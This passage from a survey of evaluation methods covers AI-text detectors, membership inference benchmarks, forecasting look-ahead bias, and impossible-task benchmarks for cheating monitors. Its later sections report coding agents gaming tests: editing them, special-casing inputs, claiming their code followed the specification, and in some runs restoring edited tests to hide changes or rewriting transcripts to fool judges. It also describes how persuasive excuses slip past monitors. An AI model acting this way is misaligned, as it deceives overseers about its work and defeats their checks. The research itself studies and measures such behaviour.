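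Such null cases are only available up to 2022. Website templates have changed since then, and people who read a lot of AI text may have started to write like it. The statistical model allows the error rates to drift after the control period, but no one has a batch of web pages from 2026 that are certain to be human-written and could be used to measure the drift.

### Essays written before the deadline

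The same method works on a small private collection. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with at least five essays. Three of the six yearly cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The last of these three had a deadline of December 1, 2022, one day after ChatGPT's release, so applicants could have used it, but probably very few did.

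Isley and colleagues used these essays to decide which detector settings to trust. They counted an applicant as an AI user if the detector flagged any one essay, so the detector had several chances to wrongly flag each applicant. Only two settings wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. The commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% when the researchers counted only its high-confidence "AI" labels, and Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged 0.3%. If errors on five essays were independent, 0.8% of applicants would correspond to about 0.16% of essays. Error rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

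In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. False positives at the rate seen before ChatGPT cannot explain the rise in flagged essays. International applicants did not have a higher false-positive rate than domestic ones, though *Style as a Confound* might lead one to expect it. Bias against non-native writers evidently depends on the detector, and researchers can check a new detector on essays written before ChatGPT by the population it will be used to judge.

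Converting the essays from their original files had left stray formatting marks and essay prompts in the text, so Isley and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to reproduce each essay without them. This could have spoiled the test, because any sentence the model reworded would have made an old human essay partly machine-written. The researchers therefore compared the versions character by character and reviewed about 1,200 suspicious cases by hand. Over all six years, the cleaning changed the detector's verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. As with the website templates, material around the writing seems to have affected the detector.

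Essays too old to be AI-written cannot show how much AI writing a detector misses. Isley and colleagues had no positive controls, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. Visokay and colleagues used text that other researchers had generated with known models. Their main detector caught only 36% of the AI-generated texts that were not in English.

### When the date separates more than it should

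In the detector studies, each old text only had to be human-written. Dates cause more trouble when researchers use them to create both halves of a test, as they did for *membership inference*, the task of deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Copyright holders want to know this about their books, and researchers about their test questions.

Testing a method for detecting training data requires *members*, texts that the model was trained on, and *non-members*. Developers of large models rarely disclose their training data, so the WikiMIA benchmark uses dates to choose both groups. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after January 1, 2023. The non-members cannot be in the training data of a model trained between those dates.

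The labels are sound, but texts from 2016 and 2023 differ in many ways that have nothing to do with training. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, exposed this problem by using methods that don't use the model. One was a rule that finds every date in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date is before 2023. Another was a *bag-of-words* classifier, which is based only on which words a text contains. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest.

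At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published method found 43.2% of WikiMIA's members, the date rule found 52.3%, and the bag-of-words classifier found 94.7%. The date rule and the classifier have no access to the model, so they must be detecting differences between the member and non-member texts rather than what the model has learned. The published method may have been detecting the same differences less effectively.

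Das and colleagues beat the best reported result on all eight benchmarks they examined. They could do so even when researchers had tried to narrow the gap in time. These are their results for WikiMIA and two benchmarks built from scientific papers on the arXiv website:

| Members and non-members | False-positive rate | Best published method | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events before 2017 and after January 1, 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
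| All papers before March 2023, and papers from March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers from February 2023 and from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the second benchmark, the blind method guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later, which produced no false positives. In the third, the two groups were only a month apart, but papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy". GPT-4 came out that month, and "iccvfinalcopy" comes from the template for a conference with a deadline that month. The margin between the two methods on this benchmark is tiny, and neither did much better than the 1% expected from guessing.

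These results show that the benchmarks could not distinguish a working method from a broken one, so the published methods may still be able to detect membership. Even when dates guarantee that every text is labeled correctly, the two groups can be easy to tell apart for reasons other than membership.

### Blind baselines as a control

Newer benchmarks apply the lesson of the 2024 results. *CheckMIABench* (2026) sorts texts by the order in which a model reads them in training, rather than by date. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts a half-trained model has already seen differ only by chance from those it has yet to see. Researchers can test a saved copy of the half-trained model, using the earlier texts as members and the later ones as non-members. They also run several blind methods to check that nothing else separates the groups. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members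 and non-members closely and adds a second version with deliberate differences between them, to measure how much such differences affect each method.

When matching is not possible, a blind baseline can serve as a control. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) asked whether an auditor could tell that a whole dataset had been used to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data. They fed the dataset to the model in many altered forms, for example with wrong labels on some rows, and trained a classifier on the model's responses.

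The entire procedure was then repeated on TabPFN-2.5, a model trained only on artificial data, with the original "member" and "non-member" labels. Because TabPFN-2.5 had not been trained on any of the datasets, any success at telling members from non-members had to come from differences between the datasets. Success on the original model therefore counts as evidence of membership only to the extent that it exceeds success on TabPFN-2.5.

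They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With their strongest type of classifier and some known members to learn from, the results were:

| Model under audit | AUC on that model | AUC on the blind model | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
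| TabDPT | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.56 | −0.02 |

TabDPT had an AUC of 0.70, but more than half of its advantage over guessing also appeared on the control, a model that never saw the data. Without the control, 0.70 would look like a fairly clear detection. With a simpler classifier, TabDPT scored 0.68 and the control 0.69, so that test gave no evidence that TabDPT had trained on the data.

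The subtraction is not exact, because the blind model has a different design and might respond less strongly than the audited model to the same differences between datasets. Some of the excess could then come from the data. An excess of 0.31 is hard to explain this way, but one of 0.04 or 0.08 is not.

### Dates that the evaluator can read

Detectors of AI writing could have a problem similar to that of the blind date rule. A detector could label a text human-written because it mentions 2015, regardless of how it is written. That detector would pass every test on old text but be useless on text with no date.

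Large language models can use a date to rule out an AI author. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, and which of the two had come up with its ideas. The models also had to explain each verdict. In 9.5% of its explanations for texts with human prose and human ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text showed it was older than language models.

The argument fails when a person had the ideas and an AI later wrote or polished the prose, because the rewritten text can still contain an old date. On such texts, Opus 5.5 was right about the prose 80.3% of the time overall, but only 35.4% when it relied on this argument. The date argument may not explain the whole gap. Some of these texts had received very light AI edits, which are hard to detect, and a model may be more likely to mention a date when it finds few other clues.

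Desai and colleagues tested the effect of dates by changing every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. This does not change who wrote a document, so the verdict should stay the same. For Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose changed, and at most four of the 190 on ideas. Running the same prompt twice changed as many verdicts. Opus 5.5's verdicts therefore hardly depend on dates, even though it cites them as evidence, which is a reason not to treat its explanations as an account of how it decides.

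DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, did worse. With the new dates, 29 of its verdicts on ideas changed to AI and one changed to human. Random variation would have produced a more even split, so the dates influenced its verdicts.

The swap removes only explicit years. A document about the 2016 Olympics still names athletes, phones and politicians of the time, and a detector could date it from those. The swap also makes some texts absurd, because they now place earlier events in 2026. A detector might reasonably flag such a text as odd, but the three stronger models apparently did not count the oddness as evidence against the author.

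### Texts that the evaluator may remember

Text old enough to guarantee a human author was also likely in the detector's training data, which is another weakness of using it as a null case. A language model may label a famous essay from 2010 as human because it recognizes the essay. Newer text avoids this problem, but its date doesn't guarantee a human author.

Visokay and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on positive controls. One of their test collections came from the dataset used to train Pangram's open model. The model appeared to catch 89.9% of fully AI-generated English text when they included that collection, but only 72.5% when they left it out. Using the higher figure would have made their estimate of AI text on the web about 20% too low.

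Desai and colleagues looked for memorization by testing detectors on newer texts. On 200 stories published or generated after the detectors' training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction, so memorization cannot account for much of the detectors' success on the older stories. False positives are harder to judge. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 English texts with trustworthy human authorship, or 0.01%. It flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after its release and that Pangram 4.1 had labeled human.

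A fifty-fold increase suggests memorization, but some of those articles may have been written by AI, perhaps by new models that Pangram does not yet recognize. Pangram's verdict is the only evidence that humans wrote them, so when another detector disagrees, either could be wrong.

Private archives offer a way around the problem. The admissions essays used by Isley and colleagues predate ChatGPT and were never on the public web, so a detector is unlikely to have been trained on them. It might still recognize the author's writing, however. Desai and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2 on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, which had never been public, and it named the reviewer correctly for 55% of them. A model with that ability could label a text human because it recognizes the writer's style, though the study did not test whether any model does this.

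An old date also doesn't guarantee that a text is entirely human-written. Some web pages in the collections that Desai and colleagues used came from before 2022 but had AI-written summaries added at the end, and others were machine-translated spam. The researchers excluded both kinds when measuring false positives. Someone who relied on the date alone would have counted correct detections as errors.

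### Forecasts that may be memories

Researchers usually grade AI forecasters with a *backtest*, which asks about past events and compares the predictions with what happened. The main problem is that a model whose training data included the outcome may recall the answer instead of predicting it. Economists call the resulting error *look-ahead bias*.

The clean solution is to ask a model only about events after its release, because it cannot have memorized their outcomes. But few such events have been resolved when a model is new. A quarterly economic figure, for example, provides only four test cases a year. Many researchers have therefore used older events and told the model to ignore anything it knows from after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares this instruction with the real ignorance of a model asked about events after its cutoff, and concludes that the instruction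 is a poor substitute.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to catch a model that disobeys the instruction. One of their tests works like this:

1. The prompt forbids the model to use any knowledge of the world from after May 15, 2002.
2. It says that today is May 15, 2005, and gives the current US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year ahead.
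3. A second prompt gives the same three figures and the same limit on knowledge, but says that today is February 15, 2030.
4. The researchers collect 100 forecasts from each prompt and compare the two distributions.

A model that used nothing from after 2002 would have no basis for treating 2005 and 2030 differently. If the forecasts differ, the model is probably using information about what happened after May 2005. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated the comparison for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and for growth and inflation as well as interest rates. None of the three open-weight models they tested (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) passed. All three date from 2025 and answer without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for current models.

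The inference depends on the date itself not affecting the model's forecasts. The model might treat February differently from May, or associate 2030 with science fiction. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by setting the limit on knowledge at August 2025, close to the models' release, and moving the supposed date forward as far as 2035. The forecasts changed a little, but in most cases much less than they did between real and fake dates.

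A model could also misread the prompt as allowing anything known by "today". A second version of the test avoids this by setting both dates to the same day, so the model may use everything up to May 2005. All three models failed this version too, but the difference in their forecasts could come from legitimate background knowledge about the economy in 2005. Such knowledge would still make the backtest misleading, because the model will lack it when it forecasts the real future. Passing would not have shown that the models avoided forbidden knowledge either, since a model that used it in both prompts could give the same forecasts each time.

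Researchers can avoid relying on instructions by training models only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of such models and checks that each cutoff is real using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rises steadily on text from after that year, as expected if the model was trained on none of it.

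The study then compares stock predictions from models with and without access to later text. With this access, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, rose from 3.20 to 3.65 for one of the study's own models and from 0.86 to 1.46 for another. Three of the four kinds of model showed this pattern, and the exception, ChronoGPT, predicted poorly in both versions. Some of the gain could come from better training data, so the comparison gives a rough estimate of the bias.

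Training a model for every date is expensive, and the resulting models are much smaller than leading ones. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a measure of how far an existing model's forecast draws on memorized outcomes, and tests it using outcomes from after the model's training cutoff. These are null cases, because the model cannot have memorized them, and the measure dropped sharply for them.

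Two models with different training cutoffs can provide a similar check. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares currency forecasts by GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's cutoff. If GPT-4o relied on memory, its advantage should grow in that period, because only GPT-4o could have seen the outcomes. But GPT-4o is also the more capable model, so its advantage might grow because it copes better with new conditions.

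### Searches that return the future

A forecaster that hasn't memorized the answer can still find it with a search engine. Researchers usually try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages from before the forecast date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested such limits on Google with 393 forecasting questions and on DuckDuckGo with 389. Later information got through on both, and it made the forecasts look much more accurate than they were. One reason for the leaks is that a page can keep its original date after someone updates it, so a page first published before an election may now report the winner.

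A page's rank in search results can reveal later information even if the page itself has never changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to articles from before 2020. Results about the US Capitol ranked highly, although the attack that made the date famous happened in 2021. Even if every article is dated correctly, the search engine's ranking reflects what people have learned since. The paper describes some of its examples as only strongly suggestive, because outsiders cannot see how a search engine ranks pages.

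Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, try to close both leaks. They use questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they choose a forecast date before the outcome could have entered the model's training data. The model can read only a fixed copy of Reddit posts from before that date, rather than searching the live web. They grade each forecast against the outcome and against the market's price on the same date, which shows what people predicted when they did not know the answer either. A question stops being a fair test once newer models have trained on its outcome, so the researchers designed the procedure to be rerun on more recent markets.

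## Impossible tasks, and the monitors and graders tested with them

A coding benchmark usually gives an AI agent a written specification and some *unit tests*, short checks that run the agent's code and compare the result with an expected value. An agent can pass by solving the task or by getting around the tests, and the score does not show which it did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests to contradict the specification and tells agents to follow the specification, so any pass should mean that the agent broke the rules. These passing runs are positive controls for a monitor that looks for cheating, because the monitor should flag them.

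### Building a task that cannot be passed honestly

Suppose the specification asks for a function f that squares a number. The original test and the two altered versions would look like this:

```
original       assert f(2) == 4

one-off        assert f(2) == 5

conflicting    assert f(2) == 4
               assert f(2) == 5
```

It is logically impossible for a function that always gives the same output for the same input to satisfy both lines of the conflicting version. The one-off version is weaker, because a function that returns 5 for this one input would pass even though it violates the specification.

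Zhong and colleagues altered tasks from two existing benchmarks. They made 103 tasks of each kind from LiveCodeBench, which contains short programming problems, and 349 of each kind from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Fixing one of these bugs can involve many files.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations, and some were faulty. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers therefore ran the altered tests on the original developers' fix and on the project with no fix, and kept a task only if both failed. If the original fix passes, the new tests don't contradict correct behavior, and if the unfixed project passes, an agent could pass by doing nothing. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the researchers didn't check its tasks.

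### How often models cheat

In the main experiments, agents could read and edit the test files but were told to stop if they found a flawed test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others added special cases for the tested inputs, interfered with how results were compared, or made their code return different results for the same input.

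Prompt wording strongly affected cheating on the short problems. On the conflicting ones, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest. The loosest prompt asked for code that follows the specification and passes all tests, while the strictest told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test. Every version forbade editing the tests. OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts and 33% under the strictest. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 the option to hand the task to a human cut that rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 far less.

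Two studies from late 2026 tested newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, used the LiveCodeBench tasks. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks of their own, each with four tests that agree with the specification and one that contradicts it. These are the shares of runs in which the agent cheated:

| Model | One-off LiveCodeBench tasks (Ghosh) | Small Python tasks (Ozer and Nti) |
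|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not tested | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | not tested | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | 86% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | not tested | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of the tasks in one set and none in the other, so a cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model. Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models generally cheated more, but here Sonnet cheated far more than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. None of the three Claude models passed a conflicting task. Neither study used the SWE-bench tasks, where cheating was most common in 2025. OpenAI and Google have released newer models than the ones in the table.

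### Whether the tasks are truly impossible

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used ImpossibleBench to study how training affects cheating. They first dropped 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks (about 16%) and 66 of 348 conflicting ones (about 19%) because the alteration had broken the test file. Some files no longer compiled, some failed when loaded, and others lacked a file they needed. Only one LiveCodeBench task in each variant had this problem.

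The validity check could not have caught these tasks, because it requires the tests to fail both with the original fix and with no fix, and a test file that doesn't run fails in both cases. The tasks are impossible because the file is broken, rather than because of the intended contradiction. This could inflate the measured cheating rate, since an agent that edits the file may only be trying to repair it. It could also lower the rate if no code can pass the tests, because an agent that would have written code to fit a wrong test can't do so.

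The check also tries only one correct solution. If a bug report leaves some behavior open, a different, equally legitimate fix might satisfy the altered test. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, a few runs still passed, and most of these seem to have produced code general enough to handle unexpected tests, which would be hard to call cheating. So the claim that every pass is a violation is a very good approximation for this benchmark, and it is closer to certain for the conflicting tasks than for the one-off ones.

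Ordinary tasks can be impossible by accident. Ghosh found that a visible test in one of the unaltered LiveCodeBench problems contradicted the problem's description, and that three agents had fitted their code to the test.

### Intent or a misread instruction

A pass shows what an agent did, but not whether it thought it was doing what the user wanted. Ozer and Nti told the agent to follow the specification, and also that the team would accept the task when all tests passed. They did not say which took priority, so an agent could reasonably have decided that the tests did.

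Two LLM judges read the reasoning, code and final report from all 467 cheating runs. In 97% of them, both judges found that the agent's reasoning recognized the contradiction, so a simple misreading does not explain those runs. In 34% of cheating runs the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice.

Ozer and Nti then repeated the experiment with added guidance in the prompt, which gave the specification priority and told the agent to leave a contradicting test failing and report it. No model cheated in any of 280 runs, although five of the seven had cheated in 88% of the matching runs without the guidance. They conclude that the original cheating reflects how each model resolved an ambiguous instruction. That is plausible, but the guidance also forbade what the agents had been doing and made reporting the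 conflict an acceptable outcome. The result therefore shows that the models obey a clear rule, but it doesn't establish how they interpreted the original prompt.

The final reports are better evidence of intent than the passes. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked for the test to be corrected, as someone who chose in good faith to follow the tests might do. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained it in 120 runs, and in 64 of them it implied that its code followed the specification. A monitor that only records whether the agent passed would treat the two models alike.

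A contradiction in plain view may also change how models behave. It gives an agent an obvious chance to cheat. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of 55 cheating runs had a special case in the first version of the code, before the agent had run a test. An agent could also infer from the contradiction that it is being evaluated. Agents remarked on this in only 1 of 570 transcripts, but the models' reasoning was hidden, so others may have noticed without mentioning it.

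Ghosh found that adding a single sentence to the prompt greatly reduced cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks with the standard prompt and on 6 when the prompt added "This session is recorded." A sentence that forbade special-casing and mentioned no observer cut the number to 1, so fear of detection isn't needed to explain the drop. In a later experiment, the prompt also offered a private tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used that tool to cheat.

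### Monitors tested on known cheating

Zhong and colleagues gave transcripts of passing runs to two monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In some of the cases they missed, the agent gave a persuasive excuse. For example, an agent that was supposed to stop using outdated settings gave them priority instead, citing "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

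These figures are sensitivities. To estimate the false-positive rate, the researchers ran the same monitors on passing runs from the original, unaltered tasks. But when they read some of the flagged runs, most turned out to be real cheating, because an agent can exploit a test even when an honest solution exists. The ordinary runs were not null cases after all. If *c* is the share of them that involve cheating and *s* is the monitor's sensitivity on them, the share it flags is

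flag rate = c · s + (1 − c) · FPR,

where *FPR* is the false-positive rate. Take 1,000 ordinary passes, of which 40 involve cheating, and a monitor that catches 30 of these and wrongly flags 20 of the other 960. It flags 5% of the runs, but its false-positive rate is only 2.1%. As long as a monitor flags cheating more readily than honest work, the flag rate is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, which is all that Zhong and colleagues claim for it.

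Real null cases would need runs in which the agent had no chance to cheat. Hiding the tests comes close, since an agent can't edit tests it has never seen or fit its code to them. In ImpossibleBench, this cut the rate of successful cheating to nearly zero. But the transcripts would then contain no test files, so a monitor could separate the two groups by differences unrelated to cheating, much as the date rule did with WikiMIA. Agents can also exploit things other than tests. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that found the official solution in a project's stored history, which hiding the tests does not prevent.

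Khursheed and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 2% of models' passing attempts on the original tasks, taken from before the models were trained to exploit tests. The models probably cheated little at that stage, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

Monitors have improved a great deal since 2025. *Hodoscope* reports results for four OpenAI models on ImpossibleBench transcripts. The last column shows what happened when the researchers added six examples of cheating to the monitor's prompt:

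| Monitor | AUC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate | Same, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped GPT-4.1 and badly hurt the best monitor, possibly because it began to look for those six patterns and neglected others.

Ghosh's monitor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheating runs on the LiveCodeBench tasks. It also flagged 5 of the 202 runs labeled honest. Three of those came from the agents that had adapted their code to fit the defective problem, and in the other two the agents had tried to install software from a sandbox with no network. The monitor described real behavior in all five, and the labels were wrong in at least three. But all 55 cheats were simple special cases on short problems, so the result doesn't show that a current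 monitor would do as well on multi-file tasks.

A monitor's sensitivity also depends on which tasks the agents cheat on. On the SWE-bench tasks, Khursheed and colleagues found that three monitors caught fewer cheats by models trained to follow a written constitution than by gpt-oss-20b, the model they were trained from. The gap mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model cheated. The trained models had mostly cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

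Without constructed cases, researchers can only compare monitors with one another. *ProgramBench* (2026) tests models on rebuilding whole programs, and in one experiment the agents had internet access but were told not to cheat. For the three stronger models, a majority of the nine LLM judges found cheating on 20–36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks, and the design provides no way to tell which judges were right.

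### Honest failures

An agent that works honestly and gets things wrong can leave the same evidence as one that games its score. A monitor that treats every gap between the reported and the real result as cheating would raise many false alarms, and testing it only on passing runs can't reveal this problem. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) uses a task in which both honest mistakes and cheating produce such gaps. The agent reconciles orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete.

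To label a run, a program replays it, undoes any known manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the manipulation had inflated it. Three scripted runs show why this step is necessary:

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders actually correct | Visible score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
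| Finished three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three and took the others off the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Sixty runs by a small Llama agent included 14 attempts at manipulation and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a monitor based on the same small model caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With another, it caught 13 attempts but flagged 20 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and flagged 1 honest failure. Its AUC was 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.93, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts and flagged 1 honest failure, but it was almost certain to catch the attempts because its rules restate the definitions behind the labels.

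Kezendirane also tried a manipulation that neither the rules nor the prompts mention, in which the agent pads its list with extra orders and completes them. In 25 such runs, Gemini usually described the padding correctly but never flagged it, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The small Llama monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but this perfect score did not show that it understood the manipulation. Its explanations described things the agent had not done, and when given extra structured evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 look-alikes.

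### Records that the agent cannot edit

A monitor can only judge what it reads, and many systems store an agent's transcript on the machine where the agent works, so the agent may be able to alter it. Ghosh kept a separate log outside the agent's reach, with a cryptographic signature on every action so that later changes would show. In three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed the impossible test, ran it and put the original back. The log recorded these changes, which left no trace in the final files.

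In a demonstration with scripted agents, an agent hid two forbidden actions from a simple keyword-based judge by rewriting its own transcript once. Real agents may rarely try this. In 40 runs, Sonnet never touched its transcript and doesn't seem to have looked for the file, but its true rate of tampering could still be as high as 8.8%.

The log did not replace the LLM monitor, because fixed rules applied to it caught only 27 of the 55 cheating runs. The rules could not detect a special case written in an unexpected form. They worked better for events that produce no text. In the later 40 runs, the log showed a network attempt that the LLM judge had missed.

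### Questions with no correct answer

Impossible cases can also be written without code. In *BSBench*, Erziev (2025) wrote 40 requests that nobody can fulfil and checked whether models' responses acknowledged this. Thirty break a rule of mathematics or logic, such as a request to draw a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8. Eight break a law of nature, and two are beyond current technology, such as recovering an unusual text from its cryptographic fingerprint. The guarantee of impossibility weakens from the first group to the last, since technology changes. Even the logical group includes a question about traveling from Mongolia to Kazakhstan across only one border, and the answer depends on what counts as crossing a border by plane. Erziev had to rewrite several tasks that turned out to be possible.

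Erziev also altered GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by replacing the correct option with a meaningless phrase or with "There is no correct answer". Scores fell by around 50% on average with the second replacement, so models often chose a wrong option over an explicit statement that none was right. With the meaningless phrase, some models wrote that no option fitted and then named the closest one, because the prompt required a letter. Erziev counted these as failures, although the format did not allow the right response. A judge that must name a winner between two identical answers has the same problem.

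The altered questions can also test an automated grader, since none of the remaining original options should get credit. BSBench's own grader, an LLM judge that decided whether each response clearly called the request impossible, was not tested this way. Erziev read some of its verdicts and found them mostly sound. A judge that always answered "no" would have given every model the worst possible score. Testing the judge on responses known to admit the impossibility, and on others known not to, would have revealed this fault.

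### Proofs of false theorems

A false statement has no valid proof, so one way to test a grader of mathematical proofs is to change a true theorem to make it false and ask a model to prove it. Every "proof" the model returns contains an error, and a grader that accepts one is wrong, even if no one has located the faulty step. The tester only has to verify that the changed statement is false, and a single counterexample is often enough.

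Models often produce proofs of false statements. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) cites BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark of theorems altered to be false, on which the best model tested returned a proof about 29% of the time. It also cites QEDBench, in which LLM judges gave nearly perfect scores to some demonstrably false derivations.

Rejecting these proofs does not show that a grader can follow an argument, because it may detect that the theorem is false without checking the steps. Testing whether it can check the steps requires flawed proofs of true theorems, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that the proof contains an error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses expert grades for solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and adds a method for generating deceptive proofs in large numbers.

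### Proof checkers that accept a contradiction

A *proof checker* such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The clearest impossible case for such a program is a proof of a contradiction. Lean has a proposition called False, and the checker's core, the *kernel*, should never accept a proof of it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a kernel error that allows such a proof is a *soundness bug*. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a checker with this bug could be made to certify any statement. One accepted proof of False is enough to show that the checker is unsound, without estimating an error rate.

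AI systems have recently found such bugs. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), an OpenAI model helped find one that Lean's developers fixed in version 4.32.1. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had reported. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to write two different proofs of False. *Keel* (2026) describes similar faults in a checker for small programs that run inside an operating system. Several of the checker's rules could produce a false fact, and a few sound steps led from that fact to a contradiction. A single certificate built this way could refute any condition given to the checker.

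A soundness bug in a proof checker doesn't invalidate most of the proofs it has accepted, because very few would make use of the bug. Researchers can recheck a proof with a separately written program, which is unlikely to share the bug.

*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of that proof, distinguishes a checker's soundness from whether a formal statement means what people intend. Attempts to prove False test only soundness. A theorem can be provable but vacuous. An example from *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) assumes that a number is both below and above zero. Any conclusion follows from those assumptions, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Catching such a theorem requires a separate tool that tries to show that the assumptions contradict each other.

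*Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested both kinds of check by planting errors in proofs about simple games. A Lean-based procedure and a simpler Python checker each rejected all 12 invalid proofs. Only the Lean-based procedure flagged the six empty theorems, through its separate audit of the theorem statements. Neither procedure detected changes the researchers had made to the rules of the game.

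## Metamorphic testing: checking relations between outputs

Some of the tests described so far, such as showing a judge two answers in both orders or changing the years in a document, don't require knowing the right verdict. Researchers only check whether the verdict stays the same after a change that should not affect it. Software engineers call this approach *metamorphic testing*, and they used it on ordinary programs for two decades before anyone applied it to language software.

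### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is anything a tester can use to decide whether an output is correct, such as a list of known answers or a person who works out the result by hand. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the *oracle problem* as the difficulty of telling whether a program has behaved correctly for a given input. Many programs have no practical oracle. For example, a route planner can quickly return a path across a large road network, but confirming that no shorter path exists means solving the problem again by another method.

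In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to test such programs. They argued that a passing test, from which testers usually learn little, is still useful because its input and output suggest further inputs whose outputs the tester can predict from the first output.

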